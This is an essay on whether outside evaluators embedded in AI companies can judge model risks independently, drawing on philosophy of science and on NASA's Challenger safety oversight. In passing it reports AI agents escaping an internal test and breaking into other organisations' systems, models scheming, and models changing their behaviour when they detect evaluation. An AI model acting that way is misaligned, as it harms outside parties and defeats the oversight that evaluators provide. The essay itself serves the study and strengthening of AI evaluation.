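# Whether evaluators embedded in an AI developer can produce independent knowledge of model risks

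## What are embedded evaluators, and what would make their knowledge independent?

An embedded evaluator is a person from outside an AI company who examines its models and safety practices, usually in its offices, with roughly an employee's access to its systems, staff and documents. The role exists because the people who know an AI model best work for its developer and have the most to lose from bad news about it, while people with no stake in the model usually know much less about it.

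Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has compared itself to a large bank. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company said that such a bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, which is why regulators place examiners inside it, though it granted that the parallel is imperfect. AI developers also face real losses. In July 2026 AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, escaped an internal test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" as a result. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document a company files in the United States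 before it sells shares to the public. A finding against its models therefore now matters to investors as well as customers.

Even honest staff at a developer can choose an easy test, or stop looking once the answer is convenient, and nobody outside would know. In a talk summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice, in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

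### What a capability evaluation is

The tests are mostly capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and here mainly whether it has abilities that could cause serious harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model that might help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Nobody can test this directly, so evaluators use proxies. They might ask the model a fixed list of questions about laboratory protocols and count the correct answers. Or they might run an uplift study, in which one group of people plans a task with the model's help, another plans it without, and the evaluators compare how far each group gets.

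Much of the scoring runs without people. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) notes that a second language model often does it. But a low score has more than one possible explanation. The model may lack the knowledge, it may refuse to share it because its developer trained it to refuse, or the tester may have asked badly. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and it takes better prompts, extra tools, more computing power, and sometimes further training of the model. Weak elicitation produces false negatives, in which the test misses a dangerous ability that the model has.

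Such a miss matters because companies act on the results. If a model does well on tests of hacking or biology, the developer may make it decline certain requests from the public; if it behaves badly, the developer may disclose this or postpone the release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger a stricter level of protection at Anthropic, after evaluators found that it might help novices build bioweapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, which disputes whether the company kept its earlier promises. Results can also affect training. Charnock and Williams's group argue that a weakness found early can be kept out of the next large training run, and that better evidence could inform decisions about how fast to proceed.

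### Four places to stand

A developer's own evaluation team has the most access to the model, but its members remain employees of the developer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes a two-stage process in which internal teams assess first the model's capabilities and then the safeguards around it. These teams can query versions of the model from different points in training, including versions that haven't been trained to refuse requests. They can also examine the model's internal computations, its training data and the logs of past incidents, and put questions to the colleagues who built it.

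The researcher at the opposite end has access only to public models, and so tests the product as sold, with safeguards that can hide how capable the underlying model is. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that limits on the number of queries may keep the sample too small for a statistically meaningful result, and that any danger comes to light only after release. However, this researcher can choose the question and publish the answer without asking anyone, though a company can suspend the account of someone whose tests break its terms of use.

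Between these two stands the outside evaluator with restricted access, who gets to test a model before release on terms that the developer sets. Three bodies do much of this work:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that Beth Barnes founded in 2022 after three years at OpenAI, partly because she felt that a neutral third party should be developing such tests, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*.
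- Apollo Research is a British organisation that looks above all for scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests the most advanced models for serious risks.

None of these evaluators is an auditor in the way an accounting firm is. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything.

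Charnock and Tlaie's group separates three things that people often conflate: an evaluator's access to the model, information about it, and time. Evaluators usually get "black-box" access, which lets them send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the internal workings and the chance to train the model further on the evaluator's own data. "White-box" access gives a full view of the internals. Information can range from a list of the safeguards in place to complete records of the developer's own tests. Time is often the most limited of the three. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and got four, NPR reports. Under a standard that several evaluators have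 adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Charnock and Tlaie's group judges that with three weeks or less, evaluators can find the obvious problems but usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones.

Some outside evaluators have had far more access to information without being embedded. For its review of a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, METR received the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of an internal critique, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. METR calls a review of this depth a high-access assessment, wherever the reviewers work.

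The fullest definition of an embedded assessment so far is in a paper by Charnock and Williams, which comes largely from GovAI, a research institute for AI governance. The paper defines it as an assessment in which independent evaluators have access to relevant internal systems, staff and non-public information comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. Evaluators could in principle have this access from home, as remote employees do, but the paper concentrates on work in the developer's offices, where evaluators pick up more context and the company can protect its secrets more easily.

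Embedded evaluators can draw evidence from a company's infrastructure, staff and internal documents. They can attack the company's monitoring software as it actually runs and see whether an alarm goes off. They can ask staff about unwritten habits and workarounds, and may hear worries that employees have not raised with management. They can use the documents to check whether a reassuring test result came from a weak test. They can also compare these sources and notice gaps between the official procedure and an engineer's account of it. Their view is still incomplete. Anthropic keeps customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models off limits. Charnock and colleagues also warn that staff may respond to an evaluator's presence by censoring themselves or taking sensitive conversations elsewhere.

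The value of such access became a practical question in autumn 2026. Models being tested internally at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to let evaluators into their companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

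### Independence comes in several kinds

To call an evaluator independent is to claim that the developer does not influence what the evaluator examines, how the evaluator judges it, or what the public gets to read. That is too much to settle with one word. At least six separate things are at stake:

- Financial independence: does the evaluator's income, or anything else of value to it, depend on the developer?
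- Organisational independence: can the developer appoint, manage or dismiss the evaluator?
- Choice of question: who decides which risks to look into?
- Choice of method: who decides how to test for them, and what would count as a bad result?
- Editorial independence: who decides what to publish, and when?
- Independence of outlook: does the evaluator bring different assumptions from the developer's, or the same ones under another employer's name?

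An evaluator can have one of these and lack another. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, is a separate organisation with its own staff and expertise. But under its present terms it needs Anthropic's approval to publish, and Anthropic chose the subject and structure of the text it is reviewing. METR does not need Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters reports that Anthropic can demand redactions within narrow categories but cannot veto the findings, and METR may publicly question the redactions.

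METR is free to publish, but it still depends on AI companies in other ways. METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. It has also disclosed, as NPR reports, that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' computing power "incentivize a cordial relationship" with them. Financial independence therefore requires more than refusing payment, because an evaluator that cannot work without access has a reason to keep the people who grant it happy. Outside funding helps, and METR's *Updates* page records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but that money cannot buy access to an unreleased model. The consulting firm Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a more familiar sort of tie, because a different part of its business works with Anthropic to promote the use of AI tools in companies.

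Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common assessment fund seeded by the Frontier Model Forum. This would make evaluators less dependent on any single company, but the industry would still be paying them. It also would not address organisational independence, since Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose who reviews them.

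An evaluator can be free to choose its method without being free to choose its question. The Frontier Model Forum credits third parties with adding "methodological independence" and with helping to confirm safety claims. But an evaluator who confirms a claim may be free to test it in any way, while the developer has still decided which claim to test. For example, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report which argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. Working partly from non-public materials that Anthropic supplied, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR exercised editorial independence in reaching that judgment, but the question and most of the evidence came from Anthropic.

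Outlook is the hardest kind of independence to secure, because no contract can guarantee it. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations have close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Long residence at a developer could increase the risk of capture, in which a checker comes to serve or share the outlook of the party it checks. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between reviews, requiring a waiting period before an evaluator may take a job at a developer, and disclosing conflicts. They think a blanket ban on prior connections would be impractical because so few people can do the work. These measures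 are sensible protections against temptation and familiarity, but they do less about an evaluator who learned the subject from the same people as the developer's staff and finds the same things obvious. The theorist Donna Haraway had this sort of difficulty in mind when she described all knowledge as situated, meaning that it is produced from a particular position.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's conditions for outside evaluators as expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. The list does not include choice of question or independence of outlook as separate conditions.

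### Relevance

An evaluator could be free in all six ways and still produce knowledge of little use. Evidence also has to be relevant, here meaning that it bears closely on the hazard as it arises in the systems and practices in use.

An accurate test result may have little relevance to the risk being assessed. If a model answers 90 of 100 virology questions correctly, and the grading contains no mistakes, the score may still be weak evidence of whether a novice with the model would get further towards a weapon than a novice with a search engine. CSET cites an early uplift study in which differences in the participants' own expertise were more likely to affect their planning of a biological attack than access to a model was. A developer may also change a model substantially in the weeks before release, so that a careful result describes a version nobody will use. A test can also accurately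 measure behaviour that occurs only in tests. Evaluators told NPR that they worry about models becoming more aware of being evaluated and changing their behaviour to pass.

More access does not guarantee relevance either. An evaluator with access to all of a model's weights could still be unable to tell whether the developer would notice one of its agents misbehaving on the company's own network. That depends on the agent's permissions, which activity the monitoring software covers, and whether anyone reads the alerts. The evaluator might learn more from a few well-chosen logs and an hour with the engineer on duty. In a paper summarised by UK AISI, the French evaluation institute INESIA advises evaluators with limited resources to determine "decision-relevance" first.

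A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for evaluators to test from outside. Charnock and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because outsiders would struggle to verify that the copy matched the original, and the original keeps changing as staff connect models to new tools and give them new permissions. The strongest reason for putting evaluators inside the company is that some of the risk lies in how its people and machines work together from day to day.

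## Can knowledge of a hazard be detached from the practices it concerns?

If some of the risk from an AI model lies in how a company's people and machines work together, anyone judging that risk has to know how they work. The worry is that someone who knows a practice well enough to judge it can no longer be detached from it. Philosophers have argued over a general form of this worry for decades, and much of their disagreement is about whether detachment is what makes knowledge objective.

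### The view from nowhere

The best-known account of detachment comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, whose 1986 book *The View from Nowhere* gave the ideal its usual name. He had already set it out in his Oxford lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979), where he describes objectivity as a method of understanding. We step back from our present view of something and form a new view that includes the old one as part of what needs explaining. The old view now counts as an appearance, which we can correct from the new position, and we can then step back again.

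For the physical world, Nagel describes three steps. First, we notice that our perceptions come from things acting on our bodies. Then we notice that the same properties act on other objects and would exist if nobody perceived them, so the real nature of things need not resemble the way they look or feel to us. Finally, we try to describe that nature without mentioning how it appears to anyone, human or not. This description leaves out colours, smells and tastes and keeps only structure, which a rational creature with quite different senses could also understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives the example of a room that has one temperature, though it may feel hot to one person and cold to another.

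Detached knowledge of AI risk is appealing because a developer and its critics could stop arguing about whether a model is dangerous if they could measure the danger as they measure temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists settling disputes, explanation, prediction and control among the attractions of the detached view, but adds that none of these strictly requires it.

Nagel himself thought the method had limits, and his main example is conscious experience. If we describe a mind the way physics describes a stone, we leave out its point of view, which is what we wanted to understand. The book is about "a single problem" (quoted in The New York Review of Books), which is how to combine one person's perspective with an objective view of the world that contains that person. *A Passion for the Beyond*, a review in the London Review of Books, points out that objectivity on this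 account is a style of understanding, not a way in which some things exist.

Some hazards, like temperature, don't depend on who is observing them. Whether a series of laboratory steps yields a working pathogen is one example. Whether a company would notice one of its agents misbehaving is harder to separate from the company's practices. Suppose the monitoring software raises an alert, and the engineer on duty ignores it because the last forty were false alarms. What the alert means to her is one of the causes of the risk, so an account that included only the software's settings would be more detached but worse. I think one part of Nagel's approach to minds also applies to monitoring. An evaluator can step back from his own view of the company and still include the engineer's view among the things he has to explain.

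### Seeing from somewhere

Donna Haraway attacks the ideal more directly in *Situated Knowledges* (1988), where she calls the claim to see everything from no particular place the "god trick". She argues mainly from the example of vision. A dog's eye, an insect's eye and the camera on a spy satellite each pick out some things and miss others. People and machines assembled the colour photographs of the outer planets from digital signals, though the pictures look like plain records of what is there. Somebody made every picture from a particular position with particular equipment, and a viewer who forgets this cannot ask what the picture leaves out.

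Haraway's complaint is partly about responsibility. If a claim comes from no stated position, nobody has to answer for it. "The model poses a low risk" is such a claim until we know who tested which version, for how long, and who decided what "low" would mean. She holds that "only partial perspective promises objective vision" because a judge who admits to a position gives other people something to check. They can work out what that position leaves out of view and look from elsewhere.

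She rejects the idea that every view is as good as any other as firmly as she rejects detachment. She describes her earlier attraction to social constructionism, the school that treats scientific claims as moves in a contest for power, and her growing nervousness about where it led. She and others had wanted a tool against bad science, and found that they had given themselves an excuse not to learn any physics. She wants an account that shows how history shapes all knowledge but still leaves room for faithful descriptions of a real world. She considers relativism another form of the god trick, because the relativist claims to be everywhere equally and so also avoids saying where he stands or examining what can be seen from there.

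Haraway also warns against supposing that any position is innocent. Many feminist writers had come to trust the view from below, that of people subject to power. She thinks there are good reasons to prefer it, since such people are more likely to notice when somebody passes off a particular view as universal. But their views need critical examination like any others. Seeing from below takes skill, and more powerful people risk romanticising the position or claiming to speak from it. Anyone who moves to a new vantage point is also accountable for the move.

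This warning applies to everybody in the debate about evaluators. Outside critics can misjudge a system even if no AI company pays them, and so can the employees who built it. An evaluator who moves into the developer's office sees the system from a new position, which raises the question of who arranged the move and on what terms.

Haraway's essay also argues that researchers should treat what they study as active, because people change when someone studies them, and a researcher who ignores this will make gross errors. At an AI developer, for example, staff can censor themselves in front of an evaluator. The point fits AI especially well because the model can also behave differently when it detects a test.

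Harding turned similar ideas into a demand on method, which she called "strong objectivity". She thought the usual requirements of impartiality, freedom from values and strict adherence to testing procedures were weak because they leave the investigators out of the investigation. She wanted researchers to examine scientists, their communities and their practices as rigorously as what those scientists study. For a review of a company's risk report, that would mean also examining where the reviewers trained, which questions they considered and dropped, and what they stand to lose. METR's disclosures about its shared offices and its staff's friendships provide some of this information, but meeting Harding's standard would require someone other than METR to investigate those ties.

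Harding also gives special weight to the perspectives of underprivileged groups. This makes her theory an awkward fit for embedded evaluation, because senior researchers at an AI company are not underprivileged. An evaluator with an employee's access sees the system as those researchers do, and may learn little about how it looks to the contract workers who rate its outputs or the people who would suffer if it failed.

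### An argument against detached knowledge of hazards

Haraway and Harding write about science in general. Someone who wanted to apply their ideas to evaluators might argue like this:

1. To define a hazard, a judge needs categories taken from the practice that gives rise to it.
2. The evidence about the hazard comes from that practice's instruments and records.
3. Interpreting the evidence takes tacit skill, the kind that people pick up by doing the work and cannot fully write down.
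4. Knowledge that depends on a practice for its categories, evidence and interpretation is not wholly detached from that practice.
5. So relevant knowledge of a hazard is never wholly detached from the practice it concerns.

The premise about categories has a good deal of support. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that observation is "theory-laden", meaning that what scientists see depends on the theory they bring. One astronomer watching a sunset sees the sun go down, while another sees the horizon come up. Evaluators use terms such as "agent", "safeguard" and "automated research and development", many of which they learned from the people who build the systems. Some of the terms also carry a judgement. Calling something a "dangerous technology", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both describes it and implies that its risks matter.

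But the premise is too strong. People can often define a harm without help from those who caused it. Hugging Face would not have needed OpenAI's vocabulary to recognise a break-in. We need to talk about permissions and monitoring when we ask how the harm came about and whether it could happen again. Even then, an evaluator can use a category without accepting what its inventors say about it. METR used Anthropic's own category when it criticised the argument in Anthropic's section on automated research and development.

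The premise about evidence is true of only some hazards. Outsiders can get a company's internal logs only if the company shares them. But anyone can question a released model, and a university could run an uplift study with nothing from the developer except a user account.

Instruments pose a deeper difficulty, which the sociologist Harry Collins called the experimenter's regress. Researchers need a working apparatus to get a correct result, but they can't tell whether the apparatus works without knowing whether its results are correct. His main case was the search for gravitational waves in the 1970s, when physicists disagreed about whether anyone had built a working detector. Elicitation, the attempt to get a model to do its best on a test, raises the same problem, since the most obvious sign of success would be a high score.

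Collins thought that scientists escape this circle through social factors, such as their careers and the interests of their community. Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher, replied that they can also reason their way out by calibrating the apparatus and ruling out sources of error one at a time. An evaluator can do some of this by trying her prompts on a model known to have the ability in question. If they fail to bring it out, she knows that the prompts can miss it. This gives her a reason beyond the developer's word to trust one test over another, though she still judges from a particular standpoint.

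Early work on temperature is an encouraging precedent. Thermometers filled with mercury, air and water gave different readings between freezing and boiling, and no one had a thermometer known to be correct to compare them with. According to the philosopher Hasok Chang, investigators settled on air because air thermometers agreed best with one another. This agreement made air thermometers dependable, though it could not prove that they tracked the real temperature better than mercury thermometers did.

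Evaluators need tacit skill to interpret failed tests. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a failed prediction never shows which of the assumptions behind it was wrong. Astronomers who find a planet away from its predicted position might doubt Newton's laws, the number of planets, or the telescope, and Duhem thought they needed "good sense" to decide. Similarly, when a model fails a hacking task, an evaluator has to judge whether the model is incapable or a tool was misconfigured. Someone who has set up hundreds of such tests will usually guess better than a newcomer.

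This premise doesn't establish that the skill belongs to the developer. Beth Barnes presumably took what she had learned at OpenAI with her when she founded METR. "The practice" in the argument could mean the work of one company or the craft of building and testing AI models in general, and the argument is much more plausible on the broader meaning. Field studies of insiders and outsiders could partly answer how far people can transfer such skill between firms and to other groups.

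I think it remains true that relevant knowledge is never *wholly* detached from the practices it concerns. That conclusion is modest, because knowledge can still be more or less detached, and it leaves open who controls the judgement. A tax inspector, for example, reads a company's own books, in the categories of accountancy, with skills she may have learned at a similar firm. Her knowledge depends on the practice of business at every point, but it does not follow that the company can tell her what to write.

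### Which kinds of independence survive

This argument doesn't affect financial, organisational or editorial independence, since none of them depends on whether the evaluator's concepts came from the industry. A developer would be wrong to argue that it should keep control over publication because all knowledge is situated. Haraway's point was that people who make judgements should have to answer for what they claim, and they can hardly do so if they aren't allowed to state it.

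An embedded evaluator can still choose her methods, with one restriction. To find out whether monitoring works, she has to test the company's actual monitoring system, because testing a different one would give her knowledge of a different hazard. She can still decide how to attack the system and what would count as a failure. She can also choose her questions, but if she learned the subject from the developer's staff, she may think only of questions they would ask themselves.

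An evaluator can have a different outlook, but cannot have no outlook or one unaffected by the practice. A biosecurity specialist, a former bank examiner and a machine learning engineer examining the same deployment would each miss something, but they would be less likely to miss the same thing. Independence of outlook is therefore more a property of a group than of a person, and a company that admits only one kind of expert cannot get it by choosing that expert well.

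### Objectivity as the property of a community

The philosopher of science Helen Longino has worked out what it would mean for objectivity to be a property of a group. She rejects an assumption she finds on both sides of the debate over science, that a rational practice cannot also be social. She thinks criticism from other people is part of what makes an inquiry rational. In a 1990 book, she called a method of inquiry "objective to the degree that it permits transformative criticism", meaning criticism that can change what the community believes and does.

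Longino sets four conditions for a community to be objective. It must have recognised public venues for criticism, take up that criticism, share public standards, and maintain "tempered equality" of intellectual authority, so that qualified people get a hearing on equal terms whatever their rank or employer. Rolin (2021) classes these as norms for communities rather than for individual scientists. A single evaluator therefore can't be objective in Longino's sense, however scrupulous she is. She can only belong to a community that is, and confidentiality makes this difficult.

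An evaluator under a confidentiality agreement can usually publish something, but her readers can criticise only what they can see. They can argue that her conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence she describes, but they can't check whether she misread the logs without seeing them. Redaction rights matter because each deletion removes something a critic could have used. Staff inside the company can challenge her reading of the logs in detail, but outsiders can't tell how the argument went or whether she gave way too easily.

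Being inside the company may help evaluators get uptake for their criticism. An evaluator who finds a gap in the monitoring can talk to the engineer responsible for it the next day, while most academic critics of AI companies have no such access. But fixing a fault is a limited sort of uptake. Longino's condition requires that criticism be able to change how a community thinks, including its standards. A company might repair every gap that an evaluator finds and never reconsider whether it should connect the model to the affected system at all. People outside the company have to take it on trust that either kind of change has happened.

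Secrecy threatens the condition about standards least. A developer and an evaluator can announce before a test what result would count as bad, without revealing the test questions or the model's weights. Scientists worried about unreliable results in their own fields recommend something close to this, since a researcher who has published her analysis plan can't quietly change it after seeing the data. Without a standard set beforehand, even a full and honest report may leave readers unable to say whether the model passed.

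Tempered equality is the hardest requirement to satisfy. It allows a community to give less weight to people who know less, but it doesn't permit the current system of access, in which a developer chooses the few people who see the evidence and can therefore speak about it with authority. A virologist without access may be better qualified than one who has it, but she will still lose any argument that depends on unpublished data. Even the evaluator inside the company is not quite the equal of the staff she questions, because she needs the company's consent to do her job and they don't need hers.

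One could loosen the secrecy without abolishing it by letting several evaluating bodies see the same confidential material, write separate assessments and criticise one another's before publication. They would form a small community of the kind Longino describes. It would be more diverse than a single team, which matters because she thinks vigorous criticism requires diverse perspectives. But if the developer picked all of the bodies, it could leave out the perspective most likely to trouble it, and might do so in good faith.

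### How much evidence is enough for "low risk"?

So far the worry has been that a judge might fail to see something. Interests can also influence a judgement even when everyone sees the same evidence and reports it truthfully.

In 1953, the philosopher of science Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they might be wrong whenever they accept one, and how much evidence they should require must depend on how bad the error would be. Approving a drug too easily may cause deaths from side effects, while being too strict may cause deaths among patients who needed it. Evidence alone can't settle how to weigh these harms against each other. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

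A little arithmetic shows how much can turn on this. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous. Let *M* be the cost of calling it low-risk when it is dangerous, and *D* the cost of holding it back when it is safe. Calling it low-risk has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *M* < (1 − *p*) × *D*, which is the same as *p* < *D* / (*D* + *M*).

If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless delay, the judge should say "low risk" only when *p* is below 1%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Two judges who use these different thresholds could study the same tests, agree that *p* is 5%, and still disagree about whether the risk is low, without either making a factual error. Much of the harm from a delay falls on the developer, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on strangers, so we should expect the developer's staff to lean towards the more lenient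 threshold unless something corrects for it.

The evaluator's own interests can also bias her. If her organisation would lose access to future models after a false alarm, then a false alarm is worse for her than for the public, which raises *D*. An evaluator who gained attention and donations from frightening findings would have the opposite bias.

Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. This is good advice for evaluators, because "we put the probability at about 5%" is more useful than "the risk is low". Gregor Betz has similarly argued that scientists can mostly avoid such value judgements by stating carefully how uncertain they are. Isaac Levi pointed out that a profession can fix its threshold for accepting a hypothesis in advance, as many fields do when they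 call a result significant at the 5% level, so that the individual scientist has no choice to make. But this requires a settled convention, and people who assess catastrophic risks from AI do not have one of comparable standing.

Heather Douglas's work suggests that Jeffrey's proposal is incomplete. She studied experiments on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Before anyone asked whether to accept a conclusion, the researchers had to classify tissue samples as benign or cancerous, and experts disagreed about many of them. The researchers also had to work out what high laboratory doses implied about much lower everyday doses. At each point they could choose a more or less cautious reading, and the choice affected the final number. Scientists who report only a probability still have to make such choices to calculate it.

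Capability evaluations involve many similar choices. A grader must decide whether a partly correct laboratory protocol counts as a success. A team must decide how many prompts have to fail before it stops trying, and someone must judge how well a written plan predicts what a novice could do in a laboratory. Each decision may be defensible, but if they all favor the same conclusion, the result will be biased even though no one has said anything false.

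Douglas accepts an indirect role for values, in which they help to decide how much evidence is enough, but forbids a direct role, in which they take the place of evidence. Critics have replied that this distinction is hard to enforce. Suppose a scientist dreads one kind of error and so picks a statistical model that is likely to favour the opposite conclusion. He may call this caution, while his opponents may say he chose his answer first. I find the objection persuasive as a complaint about enforcement, since the difference lies in the scientist's reasons, which nobody else can see.

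Other people can see the choices made in an evaluation if they have access. An evaluator inside the company could regrade the borderline cases by a stricter rule and see whether the conclusion changes. A reader of the finished report can't do this, because the report combines those cases into a percentage. Inductive risk seems to me one of the better reasons for embedding evaluators, and also a reason to require them to publish their own thresholds.

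### The charge of relativism

A developer could argue in its own defense that if everyone judges from some position and with some interest, an evaluator's criticism is only the evaluator's perspective, and the public has no more reason to believe the evaluator than the company.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several versions of a similar objection that philosophers have raised against Harding and her allies. These theories may exaggerate the influence of class, race and gender on subjects such as physics, or lose sight of what makes science better than other ways of forming beliefs. It is also unclear who should count as an equal in Longino's community, and opening a science to more standpoints is not guaranteed to make its theories more reliable.

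Haraway replies to the relativist that two people can each see from a particular standpoint without seeing equally well. Kukla (2008) develops this reply by treating objectivity as "epistemic accountability to the real". On this view, there are objective truths, and different standpoints give better or worse access to them. An engineer who reads the alerts every night still has a particular standpoint, but is better placed to know whether anyone responds to the alerts than a director who reads a monthly summary.

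This is enough to answer the developer's crude version. If an evaluator says that she turned off the alarm and no one noticed for six hours, the company can check whether that is true, and the answer doesn't depend on anybody's perspective. It helps less when two well-placed people disagree about something harder to check, such as whether next year's models will be able to run a research project unaided. These philosophers don't supply a rule for deciding which standpoint to trust in such cases. Kitcher (2002), in *The Third Way*, found Longino's account of the social side of knowledge interesting and fruitful, but thought that her pluralism was unclear and that she had not argued for it sufficiently. A community can also meet all four of her conditions and still agree on something false, though meeting them gives it a better chance of finding the mistake later.

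### Capabilities as situated accomplishments

*Constructing Capabilities*, Grill's 2024 paper at FAccT (a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing), applies this tradition to the testing of AI models. Grill argues that a capability is a "situated accomplishment", something that a model, its users, their prompts and the surrounding tools achieve together in a particular setting, rather than a fixed quantity inside the model. Grill also calls it a "contested construction", because companies and their critics compete over what the public will believe a model can do.

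The examples are mostly commercial. When Google introduced its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023, it listed a score of 90% on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects under the heading "general", against 86.4% for OpenAI's rival model. Grill objects to inferring a general ability from a good result on those questions, and would prefer researchers to replace "accuracy" with a term like "test agreement". Facial recognition is an older example of the same problem. Companies could describe their systems as highly accurate because the test photographs included few dark-skinned people, and critical researchers discovered the error only when they asked whose faces were in the set.

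Users contribute to capabilities as well. People on social media discovered that a chatbot might give better answers if they promised it a tip. One person got ChatGPT to identify an illness that doctors had been unable to diagnose, but another patient with different symptoms and a different prompt might get dangerous nonsense. Whether the model "can" diagnose illness therefore depends on who is asking and how.

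The much more plausible reading of this is that facts about what a model can do are facts about the model in a particular set-up. This explains why elicitation matters so much. A model without tools may fail at a task that the same model completes with a web browser and fifty attempts. On a stronger reading, there is no fact about what a model can do beyond the claims that powerful people get others to accept. That seems wrong to me, and the events of summer 2026 count against it, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were able to do so whether or not anyone already believed they could.

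Grill worked from public materials such as news reports and company announcements, and wrote mainly against hype, suspecting throughout that companies exaggerate. In safety testing, a company can instead have an incentive to understate what its model can do. It may want the model to look brilliant at programming in an advertisement and unremarkable at hacking in a risk report, although much of the underlying skill is the same. It can do this without falsifying either result, by trying harder to bring out the skill in the programming tests than in the hacking tests.

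Grill proposes public support for independent testing, among other remedies, but warns that companies may absorb the testers' work by fixing embarrassing discoveries while the larger problems remain. More immediately, evaluators could report every capability with the set-up that produced it: the model version, the tools, the prompts, the number of attempts and the skill of the people involved. An embedded evaluator can also find out which set-ups the company's own staff use, some of which may be stronger than anything the company sells.

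## Do insiders or outsiders judge a technology's dangers better?

If everyone judges a technology from some position, some positions must be better than others for seeing its dangers. Since the 1970s, a few sociologists and anthropologists have tried to find out which are better by studying rocket engineers, missile designers, climate modellers, physicists and hill farmers. They spent years with these people or their documents, and could work out what each group knew at the time and what it missed. None of them ran a controlled comparison of insiders with outsiders, and none was writing about AI. The closest precedent for embedded evaluation is NASA, the American space agency, which lost the space shuttle Challenger despite having safety checkers both inside and outside the organisation.

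### NASA's safety checkers

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its two solid rocket boosters, and on that cold morning one joint let hot gas escape. Engineers had known for years that gas sometimes burned the rings. In "Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control" (1990), the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why the bodies that regulated safety at NASA had not caught the problem.

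Some of those bodies were part of NASA. Its safety, reliability and quality assurance staff worked in the same buildings as the engineers and could read their documents and talk to them. But they depended on NASA for their budgets and careers, and NASA had cut their numbers. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the head of quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. A separate crew safety panel had ceased to exist several years before the accident. The night before the launch, engineers and managers held a long teleconference about the cold. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative.

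The outside body was the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the loss of a second shuttle in 2003, described NASA's safety programme before 1967 as a "loose federation" run by contractors and project offices. That year, a fire in a test capsule on the ground killed three astronauts, and Congress created the panel to provide independent oversight of space flight. Its members did not owe their careers to NASA and could criticise it freely. However, they were part-time advisers who learned about the shuttle mostly from NASA's briefings, and they could not order NASA to make changes.

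Vaughan's explanation was that the internal units had information but depended on the organisation they were checking, while the external panel had autonomy but lacked information. NASA and its contractors also ran their own affairs, which made hazards harder for anyone else to discover and investigate. Vaughan's later work suggests that it may not be enough to give a checker both the panel's autonomy and the safety office's access, which is roughly the role of an embedded evaluator.

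### How engineers came to accept the damage

Vaughan first expected to find that managers under pressure had broken the rules. After some nine years of work, she told the journalist John Davies in an interview for *Risk in the rules* (1996) that she had been mistaken. The commission had said that managers violated NASA's rules about passing safety concerns up the hierarchy. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan reports that she compared the managers' actions with the rules and found that the managers had complied. She reconstructed decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards using evidence that included interviews and more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors.

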